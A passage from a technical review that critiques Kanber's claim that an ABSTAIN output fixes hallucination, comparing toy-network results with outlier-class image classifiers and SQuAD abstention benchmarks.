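| 0.25 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% | 45% |
| 0.30 | 6.1 | less than 0.1 | 99% | 50% |

This does not fit the results. At a rate of 0.05, about seven unseen tokens should have escaped corruption. If the network had treated those seven as the baseline did, it would have hallucinated on about 35% of the unseen group, but it hallucinated on none. The share of rare facts withheld should also have more than doubled as the rate rose, but it barely changed.

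The calculation assumes that corruption happens once, before training, as in Kanber's written algorithm. Some programs instead redraw the corrupted examples on every pass. Over 50 passes, this would affect almost every token, which would explain the zeros even at 0.05. But it would worsen the mismatch on rare facts, because at rates of 0.1 and above nearly every rare token would have more ABSTAIN examples than correct ones.

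Short offsets fit the results for rare facts better. If the common facts use tokens 0 to 19, the rare facts 20 to 39 and the unseen facts 40 to 59, corruption might add a number from 1 to 10. Common facts make up 2,000 of the 2,020 training examples, so almost all corrupted examples start from them and land on tokens 1 to 29. These examples reach half of the rare tokens at any corruption rate, and none of the unseen ones. The network would then abstain on roughly half of the rare facts, much as it did, and its abstention on unseen tokens would be real generalisation. If the unseen tokens lay between the common and rare ones, offsets long enough to reach the rare tokens would also cover the unseen ones.

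Both layouts are guesses, because the paper doesn't describe the offsets or the numbering of the tokens. The experiment's code, for which the paper names a repository, would settle the matter because it has to specify both. The claim that corruption reached the test tokens is therefore an inference from the procedure, and the results rule out only the simplest version of that claim.

### ABSTAIN as the default output

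The network may instead have learned to output ABSTAIN by default, when nothing it has memorised applies. This would explain why, at a corruption rate of 0.05, it abstained on every unseen token, including any that corruption had missed.

Larger networks behave somewhat like this. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input, which for a classifier trained with cross-entropy is the share of each label in the training set. The paper's explanation is that an unfamiliar input produces weaker signals in the later layers, so the terms that do not depend on the input increasingly determine the output.

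At a corruption rate of 0.2, about 17% of the toy network's training examples are labeled ABSTAIN, and about 4% are labeled with each common answer. A network that fell back on these label frequencies would abstain. At a rate of 0.05, there are about 101 ABSTAIN examples and 100 for each common answer, so ABSTAIN would have almost no lead.

The baseline's errors are a bigger difficulty. Its training set has no ABSTAIN examples, and each common answer makes up about 5% of the labels. If the baseline predicted those frequencies for unseen tokens, its top answer would have a probability of about 5%, and Kanber would have recorded no hallucinations. Instead, it gave 19 of the 20 answers a probability above 50%.

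This is less surprising given where the drift usually occurs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts that it occurs in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, and attributes it to distant inputs, for which the network outputs little more than its fixed terms. An unseen token in the toy network is not distant in that sense, because its random starting numbers may be as large as those of a token seen in training.

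A looser version of the explanation is still plausible. With uniform offsets at a rate of 0.05, about 64 of the 100 tokens would have at least one ABSTAIN example, while each common answer belongs to a single token. A network that has to give the same output for dozens of unrelated sets of random numbers may well give it for a new set too. In that case, the network would output ABSTAIN by default, except for the facts it had memorised.

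But a learned default does not easily explain the nine missing rare facts. The baseline shows that the network can store all 40 facts, and 50 passes should be enough for it to learn an exception, unless other examples contradict that exception. The missing facts therefore suggest that corruption did reach some of the rare tokens. Most likely, some rare tokens had conflicting labels, and the network also learned a default for at least some of the unseen ones.

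### Two missing comparisons

The test would separate generalisation from memorised abstention if corrupted tokens never landed on the 20 unseen test tokens. The program could ensure this by redrawing the offset whenever one did. Alternatively, if each fact has its own input, the toy has 40 other tokens that belong to no fact, and these could supply the ABSTAIN examples.

Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, took this precaution in a study of speech recognisers that invent text when nobody is speaking. Their final test used 300 clips with speech and 300 without, none of which shared a recording or a speaker with the clips used to develop their methods. They also wrote a program to detect overlaps and checked that it rejected a deliberately contaminated list.

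Kanber also doesn't compare the network with a plain confidence threshold, which would withhold the least confident answers. The only baseline has to answer everything. To match the network with ABSTAIN, a threshold would have to let through 31 right answers and no wrong ones, which is possible if at least 31 of the 40 trained facts have a higher top probability than all 20 unseen tokens. The paper reports only that 19 of the unseen tokens were above 0.5. If they were at 0.6 and the trained facts at 0.99, a threshold of 0.9 would remove every hallucination and keep all 40 right answers, which would beat ABSTAIN. If the unseen tokens were also at 0.99, a threshold couldn't separate them from the trained facts.

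Results from larger systems make this a serious omission. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) examined classifiers with an extra abstention output and found that their advantage came from better training of the whole classifier. Using the ordinary classification scores to decide which predictions to withhold worked better than using the abstention output.

The speech recognisers show how much a threshold can do. Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, has a special token for "no speech", yet the small version that Borodin and colleagues tested produced text for 96.2% of 630 clips without speech. When they withheld the transcript if the score of the no-speech token was high enough, the figure fell to 4.3%, and they rejected no more than 10% of the clips with real speech. They also retrained the output weights of another token, which marks the end of the transcript. This cut invented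 text to 0.2%, but left the transcript empty for 67.7% of the clips with real speech. (These figures come from clips that they had used during development, so they may be somewhat flattering.)

### Is the forced choice to blame?

Kanber concludes from the toy network and a later reading comprehension test that hallucinations are "primarily an architectural constraint problem". On this view, a network guesses because it must always choose something from a fixed vocabulary. Kalai and colleagues blame training and scoring that reward guessing, but Kanber presents the forced choice as the more fundamental cause.

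The toy experiment cannot show which of these views is right, because it changes the architecture and the training together. The network with ABSTAIN has both a new output and hundreds of new examples that show when to use it. Training a third network with 101 outputs and no corrupted examples would isolate the effect of the extra output. This network would probably do no better than the baseline, because it would have no examples labelled ABSTAIN.

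The opposite experiment would also help. A network with the original 100 outputs could be trained on the same corrupted inputs, with a target probability of 1% for every answer. If the network learned this and applied it to unseen tokens, no answer's probability would come near 0.5, and the hallucination rate by Kanber's definition would be zero without an ABSTAIN output. The probabilities over a fixed vocabulary must sum to one, but none has to exceed 0.5. The forced choice therefore explains why the baseline gives some answer to an unseen token, but not why it is confident.

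In larger models, the option to abstain has not been enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Whisper, for example, had a token for silence and still hallucinated. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option for abstaining. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −3, and they varied only the reward for abstaining. A random guess among the four answers earns −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. When abstaining earned −3, the model increasingly guessed as the questions became less familiar. When abstaining earned 0, it increasingly abstained.

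The choice of training examples for abstention also matters. In another experiment, on trivia, Kang and colleagues trained one model to reply "I don't know" to questions it was unlikely to be able to answer, and it then abstained more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. A second model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, but for questions picked without regard to familiarity, and its abstentions did not track what it knew.

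The toy network tolerates careless labelling because its common facts appear 100 times each. Four stray ABSTAIN examples cannot outweigh 100 correct ones, but they easily outweigh one or none, so the network abstains on unseen and rare tokens even if corruption scatters the ABSTAIN examples evenly. A set of trivia questions in which each question appears once lacks the repeated correct examples needed to outweigh stray ABSTAIN labels.

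The toy network supports a narrower conclusion than Kanber's. It shows that a network can learn one extra output with an unchanged loss, and use it on every unseen token without losing any of its common facts. This may not carry over to what a language model doesn't know, because every fact in the toy has a single token as its input, so an unknown fact is always an unfamiliar input. A question about an obscure person's birthday consists of familiar words in a combination the model has not learned. A closer toy would use two input tokens, one for a person and one for a property such as a birthday. The network would be trained on each token in other pairs, then tested on pairs it had never seen.

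## Image classifiers with an extra class for unfamiliar pictures

Kanber made abstention examples by damaging the training inputs. Researchers who build image classifiers usually collect pictures from outside the task instead and label them all "abstain". Such a collection is called an outlier set, and corruption augmentation creates one from the training data itself. Any class label given to a picture from outside the classifier's classes is false, so a hallucination here means labelling an unfamiliar picture instead of abstaining.

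### Training on 100,000 random pictures

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, added an extra class to classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are sets of small photographs with 10 classes (such as cats, dogs and trucks) and 100 classes. To train the extra class, the researchers used 100,000 unlabelled outlier pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million. They did not curate these pictures, and assumed only that most lay outside the task. They used the ordinary cross-entropy loss and image networks common at the time (ResNet-34 and two sizes of Wide ResNet).

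The finished classifier rejects a picture when the probability of the extra class is above a threshold, even if another class is more probable.

The test pictures came from sources not used as outliers in training. For each method, the researchers set the threshold so that the classifier rejected 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, then measured how many of the task's own pictures it also rejected. The table gives these false alarms for ResNet-34. The "threshold" columns are for an ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold.

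| Unfamiliar pictures | CIFAR-10, threshold | CIFAR-10, extra class | CIFAR-100, threshold | CIFAR-100, extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN) | 19.2% | 0.3% | 35.6% | 5.4% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 26.5% | 0.0% | 55.2% | 29.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 24.6% | 1.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Objects (Tiny ImageNet) | 26.2% | 0.3% | 37.3% | 10.2% |
| Random noise | 52.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% | 0.9% |

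The extra class removed almost all false alarms on CIFAR-10. It helped less on CIFAR-100, where the classifier still had to reject 40% of the CIFAR-100 pictures to catch 95% of the pictures of house numbers.

As in the toy experiment, only the network with the extra output had trained on abstention examples, so the gain could come from the output or the examples. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, is a better comparison because it also trains on an outlier set but has no extra output. It trains the network to assign equal probability to every ordinary class for each outlier, much like the experiment suggested above for the toy network.

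Thulasidasan and colleagues report that the extra class also often did better than outlier exposure. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the false alarm rate on LSUN scenes was 9.3% with the extra class and 57.5% with outlier exposure. On Places365, the rates were 23.4% and 49.8%. The two methods did about equally well on house numbers and noise. But the figures for outlier exposure came from its original publication, so the networks may have differed in more than the extra output.

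They also tried the method on text, using a small recurrent network with Wikipedia text as the outlier set. When the network sorted newsgroup posts by topic, the extra class had fewer false alarms than outlier exposure on all five kinds of unfamiliar text. Results varied widely when it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. False alarms rose from 33.0% to 70.9% with image captions as the unfamiliar text, but fell from 32.6% to 0.7% with film reviews from another site, IMDB. The IMDB result is a doubtful success because the classifier could probably have judged many of those reviews correctly, so treating them as outliers rewards it for abstaining too often.

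### What the extra class learns

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out what an extra class would learn under ideal conditions. Let p(i) and p(o) be the shares of training pictures that come from the task and from the outlier set, and let p(x|i) and p(x|o) be how common pictures like x are in each. Then p(x|i)p(i) is the share of all training pictures that are like x and come from the task, and p(x|o)p(o) is the share that are like x and come from the outlier set.

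Only the outliers have the label "abstain", so the ideal abstention probability is their share of the training pictures like x:

p(abstain | x) = p(x|o)p(o) / [p(x|i)p(i) + p(x|o)p(o)]

The probability of the extra class for a picture x is the chance that a training picture like x came from the outlier set. The ordinary classes divide the remaining probability in the same proportions as they would without the extra class.

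For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, of which 5,000 show dogs. Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 outliers, or 1,000 pictures, happen to show dogs as well. Then p(i) is 1/3, p(o) is 2/3, p(x|i) is 0.1 and p(x|o) is 0.01, so the abstention probability for a typical dog is

(0.01 × 2/3) / (0.1 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 2/3) = 1/6, or about 17%

Counting gives the same answer, since 1,000 of the 6,000 dog pictures are labelled "abstain". The classifier can still recognise dogs, so an outlier set does not have to be completely clean. But CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, so 1,000 stray outliers showing one of those classes would raise its abstention probability to 67%. The toy network may have lost its rare facts in the same way.

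Now take a picture that is rare in both sets, such as an X-ray. Suppose that a picture like it has a probability of one in a billion under the task data and one in ten billion under the outlier set:

(10⁻¹⁰ × 2/3) / (10⁻⁹ × 1/3 + 10⁻¹⁰ × 2/3) = 1/6

The X-ray is a hundred million times rarer than the dog in both sets, yet it gets the same abstention probability, because that probability depends only on the ratio between a picture's frequencies in the two sets. The extra class therefore measures whether a picture looks more like the training outliers than like the task data, not how unfamiliar it is.

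In practice, neither set would contain such an X-ray, so training would not directly determine the output for it. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that their formulas describe an ideal that a real network may approach extremely slowly. But one of their experiments shows the predicted weakness. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the only outliers and set the threshold so that it accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. It rejected every house number in the test but accepted 100% of pictures made of random pixels. When they used ordinary photographs as the outlier set instead, it rejected all the random pictures.

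The network can also learn an irrelevant difference between the two sets. For instance, if a program shrinks the outliers with a different method from the one used for the task pictures, the network can recognize the outliers by the traces of that method. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a detector could then separate its training pictures perfectly but learn nothing that helped it detect other outliers. They recommend a large and varied set of outliers made up mainly of natural images.

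### Two scores from the same network

A developer can decide which pictures to accept by using either of two scores. The non-abstention score is one minus the abstention probability. The top-class score is the highest probability among the ordinary classes. These invented outputs show how they can disagree:

| Picture | Abstain | Highest ordinary class | Non-abstention score | Top-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
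| Dog | 0.02 | dog, 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Wolf | 0.10 | dog, 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Sofa | 0.97 | truck, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier accepts the dog and rejects the sofa under either score. It accepts the wolf under the non-abstention score, and would then call it a dog, but rejects it under the top-class score. The top-class score equals the non-abstention score multiplied by the classifier's confidence in its answer given that the picture belongs to the task. For the wolf, this is 0.90 × 0.5.

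If the outliers encountered in use come from the same distribution as the training outliers, the non-abstention score separates them from task pictures as well as any score can. The top-class score depends less on which outliers were used in training, because a picture that the extra class misses can still be rejected if it has no clear label. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the top-class score as the safer choice when a developer does not know which outliers to expect.

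The top-class score also has an advantage for preventing false answers in general, because a classifier can be wrong about pictures that do belong to the task. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for a system that has to avoid both kinds of error. It should reject a picture when

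(1 − a − b) × (1 − confidence) + b × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > a

where a is the cost of rejecting a task picture, b is the cost of answering on an outlier, and 1 − a − b is the cost of mislabelling a task picture. Confidence is the probability of the best label if the picture belongs to the task, and the last ratio is how common the picture is among outliers relative to task pictures. If b is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's, which looks only at confidence. If a and b sum to one, only the ratio matters.

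A network with an extra class provides estimates of both quantities. For the wolf, confidence is 0.5. The ratio is (0.10 / 0.90) × p(i)/p(o), or about 0.06 with twice as many outliers as task pictures. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.06, or about 0.27. This is greater than a, so the system should reject the wolf, almost entirely because its label is unclear. The ratio in the rule refers to the outliers that the system will encounter in use, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the outlier set resembles them.

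### Near and far outliers

House numbers and noise are far outliers for a classifier of animals and vehicles, because they have little in common with its classes. A wolf is a near outlier for a classifier that knows dogs. (For a model that reads ordinary prose, scrambled text is a far outlier.)

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested how much the extra output itself contributes by training several methods with the same network, schedule and outlier set, which was about nine million photographs from OpenImages. One method had an extra class, another had a detector (a separate yes-or-no output that used the same inner layers as the classifier), and a third was outlier exposure, with its uniform targets. The table shows the share of outliers that each method accepted when it accepted 95% of the task's pictures. The earlier table instead reports false alarms at a fixed share of outliers caught.

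| Method | CIFAR-10 task: house numbers (far) | CIFAR-10 task: CIFAR-100 pictures (near) | CIFAR-100 task: house numbers (far) | CIFAR-100 task: CIFAR-10 pictures (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with threshold | 47.9% | 60.4% | 75.5% | 80.6% |
| Extra class, non-abstention score | 2.4% | 72.0% | 11.6% | 93.9% |
| Extra class, top-class score | 7.5% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Detector combined with classifier | 8.6% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 82.7% |
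| Outlier exposure | 9.6% | 54.1% | 47.4% | 84.6% |

Training on an outlier set helped a great deal with far outliers. The non-abstention score did best on house numbers. All four methods that used outliers rejected every classroom photograph, while the ordinary classifier accepted at least half of them.

For near outliers, the benefit almost disappeared. With the top-class score, the classifier with the extra class accepted 55% of near outliers on the CIFAR-10 task, compared with 60% for the ordinary classifier. On the CIFAR-100 task, it did slightly worse than the ordinary classifier. Using the non-abstention score was worse on both tasks than using no outlier set.

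The methods that used outliers mostly performed similarly. Across five combinations of task and outlier set, the extra class accepted 19% to 20% of outliers on average, the detector 18% to 19%, and outlier exposure 20%. The ordinary classifier accepted 61%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on outliers, and a network can get nearly all of it without an abstention output. This is evidence against Kanber's view that the lack of such an output is the main cause of hallucination, at least for unfamiliar pictures.

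An extra class can still distinguish unfamiliar pictures from familiar but ambiguous ones, which uniform targets cannot do. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has the same design everywhere, so the best prediction from that side is an equal probability for every country. Outlier exposure would teach the network to give the same output for a poker chip. With an extra class, the network would give the chip a high abstention probability and the coin a low one. But the classifier should also abstain on the common side of the coin, since that side shows nothing about the country. The coin's non-abstention score would be high, so a classifier using that score would guess a country, whereas its top-class score would be low. Distinguishing the coin from the chip is useful mainly if the system can respond to them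 differently, for example by asking the user to turn the coin over.

The choice of outlier set made more difference than the choice of method. In separate runs with Tiny Images as the outliers, the extra class accepted only about 24% of the CIFAR-100 pictures on the CIFAR-10 task. The creators of CIFAR had selected its pictures from Tiny Images, so these outliers were unusually close to the test. Thulasidasan and colleagues had the benefit of the same overlap, although they didn't test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Even with Tiny Images, a classifier for CIFAR-100 accepted about 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures. (The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn it, after other researchers found offensive pictures in it.)

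### Outlier sets in recent benchmarks

These experiments are now several years old and used very small pictures. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, compared the same approaches under OpenOOD v1.5, a standard protocol that fixes the test sets. They included ImageNet-200, a task with 200 classes of larger photographs, for which the outlier set was the other 800 classes of the ImageNet collection. The table again shows the share of outliers accepted when the classifier accepts 95% of task pictures:

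| Task | Outliers | Ordinary classifier | Extra class | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.2% | 22.6% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.7% | 14.4% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.8% | 30.5% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.7% | 51.1% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 54.8% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 35.4% | 34.3% | 35.2% |

The extra class and outlier exposure again perform similarly. On the CIFAR tasks, both now help with near outliers, but the outlier set may explain part of this. That set and some of the near outliers in the test came from Tiny ImageNet, though from different classes.

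On ImageNet-200, the extra class made almost no difference. T2FNorm, a method that changes how the network trains but uses no outliers, accepted 25.3% of far outliers, compared with 34.3% for the extra class. Wan and colleagues propose replacing the uniform targets of outlier exposure with softer ones, so that a school bus can be labelled as more like a truck than a cat. This reduced the share of outliers accepted on ImageNet-200 by about two percentage points. The extra class also lowered classification accuracy by a little over one point on both CIFAR tasks, which did not happen in the 2022 experiments.

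An experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the results depend so much on the outlier set. The classifier had to tell keyboards from porcupines, and its extra class was trained on cups and skyscrapers. As the formula predicts, the extra class worked on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Li and colleagues consider an extra class the most natural remedy for a classifier that cannot represent "none of these", but only if its examples represent what the system will encounter. They doubt that this is realistic for a task such as driving, where unexpected situations keep changing.

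An extra class can still work very well on a narrow task. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier to recognise four diseases and healthy leaves in photographs of apple trees, with 1,600 varied pictures as outliers for the extra class. The test outliers were pictures of cars, textures and flowers. For all three, a randomly chosen outlier scored as more outlier-like than a randomly chosen leaf at least 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier with a threshold managed 48% for cars, 78% for textures and 42% for flowers, compared with 50% by chance.

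The leaf photographs all look much alike, which probably makes them easy to separate from almost anything else. The flowers were the outliers most similar to the leaves in the test, but an apple leaf with a disease the classifier had never seen would be harder to reject. The classifier with the extra class was also trained differently from Shah's version of outlier exposure, which scored between 83% and 93%, so the gap between the two methods is weak evidence that the extra output itself helps.

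Some newer benchmarks try to keep the training outliers from being too similar to the test outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) allows only far outliers in training when the test uses near ones, and vice versa. This is a stricter test of whether abstention carries over to new kinds of outliers. *BootOOD* (2025) avoids real outliers and builds artificial ones from the network's internal representation of task pictures, partly because even a carefully chosen outlier set may not match the fine distinctions of a task.

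Training on outliers can also make a classifier worse at pictures it should be able to classify. Li and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on pictures that belonged to the training classes but looked different from the training data. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these pictures by more than 10%. They did not report this test for classifiers with an extra class, which might also lose accuracy if such pictures resemble the outliers.

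Finding suitable outliers is no easier for text. A common choice is C4, a very large collection of web text. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes it as a stand-in because training data rarely represents all the outliers a system will meet. Scrambling ordinary sentences is simpler, but it produces only far outliers.

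## A reading-comprehension model trained to abstain on scrambled text

Kanber's second experiment applies corruption augmentation to reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question using a given passage. The model learned to abstain on most nonsense questions. But at the corruption rate Kanber favours, it gave about as many wrong answers to ordinary questions as before.

### Finding an answer in a passage

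The ordinary questions come from version 1.1 of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Paid workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, *SQuAD*, 2016). Every answer is a span, meaning a run of consecutive words in the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", from the phrase "falls under gravity" in the paragraph.

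Kanber used a distilled BERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT. Such models usually score each position in the passage twice, once as the start of the answer and once as its end, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model is therefore forced to choose between positions in the passage rather than words in a vocabulary.

Kanber added an ABSTAIN token to the model's vocabulary, corrupted some of the training passages and labelled them ABSTAIN. Kanber doesn't explain how a model that answers by selecting spans of the input can select the new token. One way would be to put the token in every input so that the model can select it as a span.

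### Results on nonsense and ordinary questions

Kanber trained the model three times at each corruption rate, with different random seeds. The table shows the averages of the three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and abstentions.

| Corruption rate | Ordinary: right | Ordinary: abstained | Ordinary: wrong | Nonsense: abstained |
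|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8 ± 1.4% | 0.3 ± 0.1% | 41.9% | 0 ± 0% |
| 0.05 | 56.0 ± 1.6% | 2.3 ± 0.3% | 41.7% | 55.5 ± 21.0% |
| 0.10 | 55.0 ± 1.0% | 3.2 ± 0.6% | 41.8% | 89.0 ± 7.8% |
| 0.20 | 55.2 ± 2.4% | 8.5 ± 1.1% | 36.3% | 94.5 ± 7.8% |

In the abstract, Kanber reports 95% abstention on nonsense questions at "the optimal corruption level", which matches the result at a corruption rate of 0.20. But in the text and the graph, Kanber identifies 0.10 as the "sweet spot", and abstention at that rate is 89%.

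The results at 0.05 varied widely between runs. For example, three runs that abstained on about 35%, 56% and 77% of the nonsense questions would produce the average and spread in the table. At this rate, whether the method works depends a good deal on the random seed. The gap between 89.0% at 0.10 and 94.5% at 0.20 is smaller than the spread at either rate, so three runs can't establish that 0.20 is better on nonsense.

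The first row helps show whether the extra output does anything without abstention examples, which the toy experiment left open. The model trained without corruption abstained on 0.3% of ordinary questions, so it apparently had the ABSTAIN option too, but it never abstained on nonsense. The option had no effect until the training data included examples of when to use it, which is further evidence against Kanber's architectural explanation.

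The results on ordinary questions don't support Kanber's conclusion that the trained model "knew when it did not know". At a corruption rate of 0.10, the share of wrong answers was 41.8%, compared with 41.9% without corruption. The risk, which counts only the questions answered, rose from 42% to 43%. (This assumes that accuracy is a share of all questions, as in the toy experiment. If it excludes abstentions, wrong answers rose slightly.) The baseline was weak, so there was plenty of room for improvement. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019) reports that such a model matched the reference answer exactly on 77.7% of SQuAD 1.1 questions, about 20 percentage points more than Kanber's baseline.

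On ordinary questions, 0.20 looks better than 0.10. The model abstained more often but gave as many right answers, so the extra abstentions seem to have replaced wrong ones. The standard deviation in accuracy was 2.4 points, so this could be chance. The result is worth testing with more runs and against a plain confidence threshold, which Kanber again leaves out.

Abstaining on gibberish can help, for instance when a scanner garbles a document. But users mostly ask sensible questions, and as with the image classifiers, success on far outliers such as scrambled text is weak evidence of success on near ones. Kanber doesn't say what the nonsense questions looked like or how many there were, so it's unclear even how similar they were to the corrupted training passages.

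### Unanswerable questions that look answerable

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0 in *Know What You Don't Know*. It adds 53,775 unanswerable questions about the paragraphs in the original 2016 SQuAD. They asked workers to write questions that were on topic and had a plausible wrong answer in the paragraph. One paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales", followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a model could wrongly answer with the name of the 1940 act.

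Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions. In 21, the writer had swapped a name, number or date, for example by asking about a fourth report when the paragraph described the third. Another 20 used an antonym. A further 24 asked for something the paragraph didn't mention, such as who discovered a bacterium. Seven turned out to be answerable.

The plausible answers misled both models and people. When they answered an unanswerable question in the 2018 study, about half of their answers were exactly the wrong answer that the question's writer had marked.

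### How the no-answer option is trained and scored

The models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested learn to predict the probability that a question has no answer, along with probabilities for the possible answers. They abstain if the no-answer probability exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose to maximise the score on a separate set of questions.

This did slightly better than picking the most probable output. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that this is because about 33% of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with 49% of the test questions. A model's no-answer probability reflects the mix it trained on. If a model is well calibrated for the training mix and gives a question a 40% chance of being unanswerable, the equivalent chance in the test mix is about 56%. Lowering the threshold for abstaining corrects for this difference.

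A program earns 1 point on an answerable question if its answer exactly matches a reference answer. A second score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. On an unanswerable question, the program earns 1 point for abstaining and 0 for anything else. A program that always abstains therefore scores 48.9 out of 100 on the test set.

These rules differ from the points system with an error penalty, because abstaining earns a point only if the question really is unanswerable. Let u be the chance that it is, and s the chance that the model's best span is exactly right. Abstaining has an expected score of u, and answering has an expected score of s, so the model should answer whenever

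s > u

If s is 0.45 and u is 0.40, the model should answer, although its answer is more likely to be wrong than right. If the passage is certain to contain an answer but the model has only a 5% chance of finding it, the model should still guess. SQuAD 2.0 rewards a model for recognising unanswerable questions, but not for withholding doubtful answers to answerable ones.

### Human-written and automatic examples

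Corruption augmentation is attractive because it produces abstention examples without human effort. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared their human-written questions with those produced by two automatic methods, both much subtler than scrambling. One pairs a question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen because it shares words with the question. The other edits an answerable question by rule, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some words with their antonyms.

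They trained and tested three models separately on each kind of question, mixed with answerable ones. The table gives the F1 scores:

| Model | Different paragraph | Edited by rule | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The best model scored at least 15 points lower on the human-written questions than on the programs' questions, even though it had trained on human-written ones. People scored 89.0 on the human-written set. The programs' questions are easier to detect, presumably because of clues such as a paragraph with no name of the right type.

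This comparison doesn't test transfer, because no model was trained on automatic examples and then tested on human-written ones. But a model can learn to detect scrambled word order without checking the passage against the question. The treaty question requires that check, so there is little reason to expect Kanber's training to help with it.

### How current models do

Language models have become much better at these questions. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) gave five models 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of them unanswerable. They prompted the models to return an empty pair of brackets if the passage didn't support an answer. They also fine-tuned three of the models on 87,000 other SQuAD 2.0 questions with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

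| Model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 5.4% | at most 6.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 6.0% | at most 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 11.9% | at most 6.2% |

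The last three figures are upper limits because they also include answers that didn't match a reference answer.

Fine-tuning cut Llama 3 8B's false answers by more than three quarters. The model could already abstain in the same way before fine-tuning, so the gain came from the training examples. Training on plausible questions, unlike Kanber's corrupted passages, reduced errors on plausible questions. But the training and test questions came from the same project, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning helps with other kinds of unanswerable question.

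Less direct training has had weaker results. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026), a Qwen3 model and a Llama model that learned from the outputs of other models correctly abstained on 72% and 73% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

For the strongest models, errors in the answer key may now be a bigger problem than hallucination. Sekharan and colleagues gave another model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, each passage and question with Claude's or Gemini's answer, but without the official label. It accepted 385 of Claude's 426 answers to "unanswerable" questions and 517 of Gemini's 564. If those judgements are right, Claude and Gemini each gave unsupported or incomplete answers to less than 1% of the unanswerable questions.

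No person checked these judgements, and Sekharan and colleagues caution that they don't prove the labels wrong. But Claude's accepted answers cover 7.7% of the questions labelled unanswerable, close to the 7% that Rajpurkar and colleagues found answerable in their small sample. The fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B may therefore beat Claude partly because it learned to reproduce the annotators' decisions, including their mistakes.

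### Subtler defects and longer documents

Newer tests show that the problem is not solved outside SQuAD 2.0. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used language models to alter questions that leading models could answer, or the passages that went with them, for example by adding a contradiction or removing a necessary fact. Some changes were mild enough that a good model should still answer. For the others, the model had to decline and identify the right reason. The best model with one passage did so 73% of the time, and the best with several documents did so only 47% of the time.

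These figures understate how often the models abstained, because declining for the wrong reason counts as a failure. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered.

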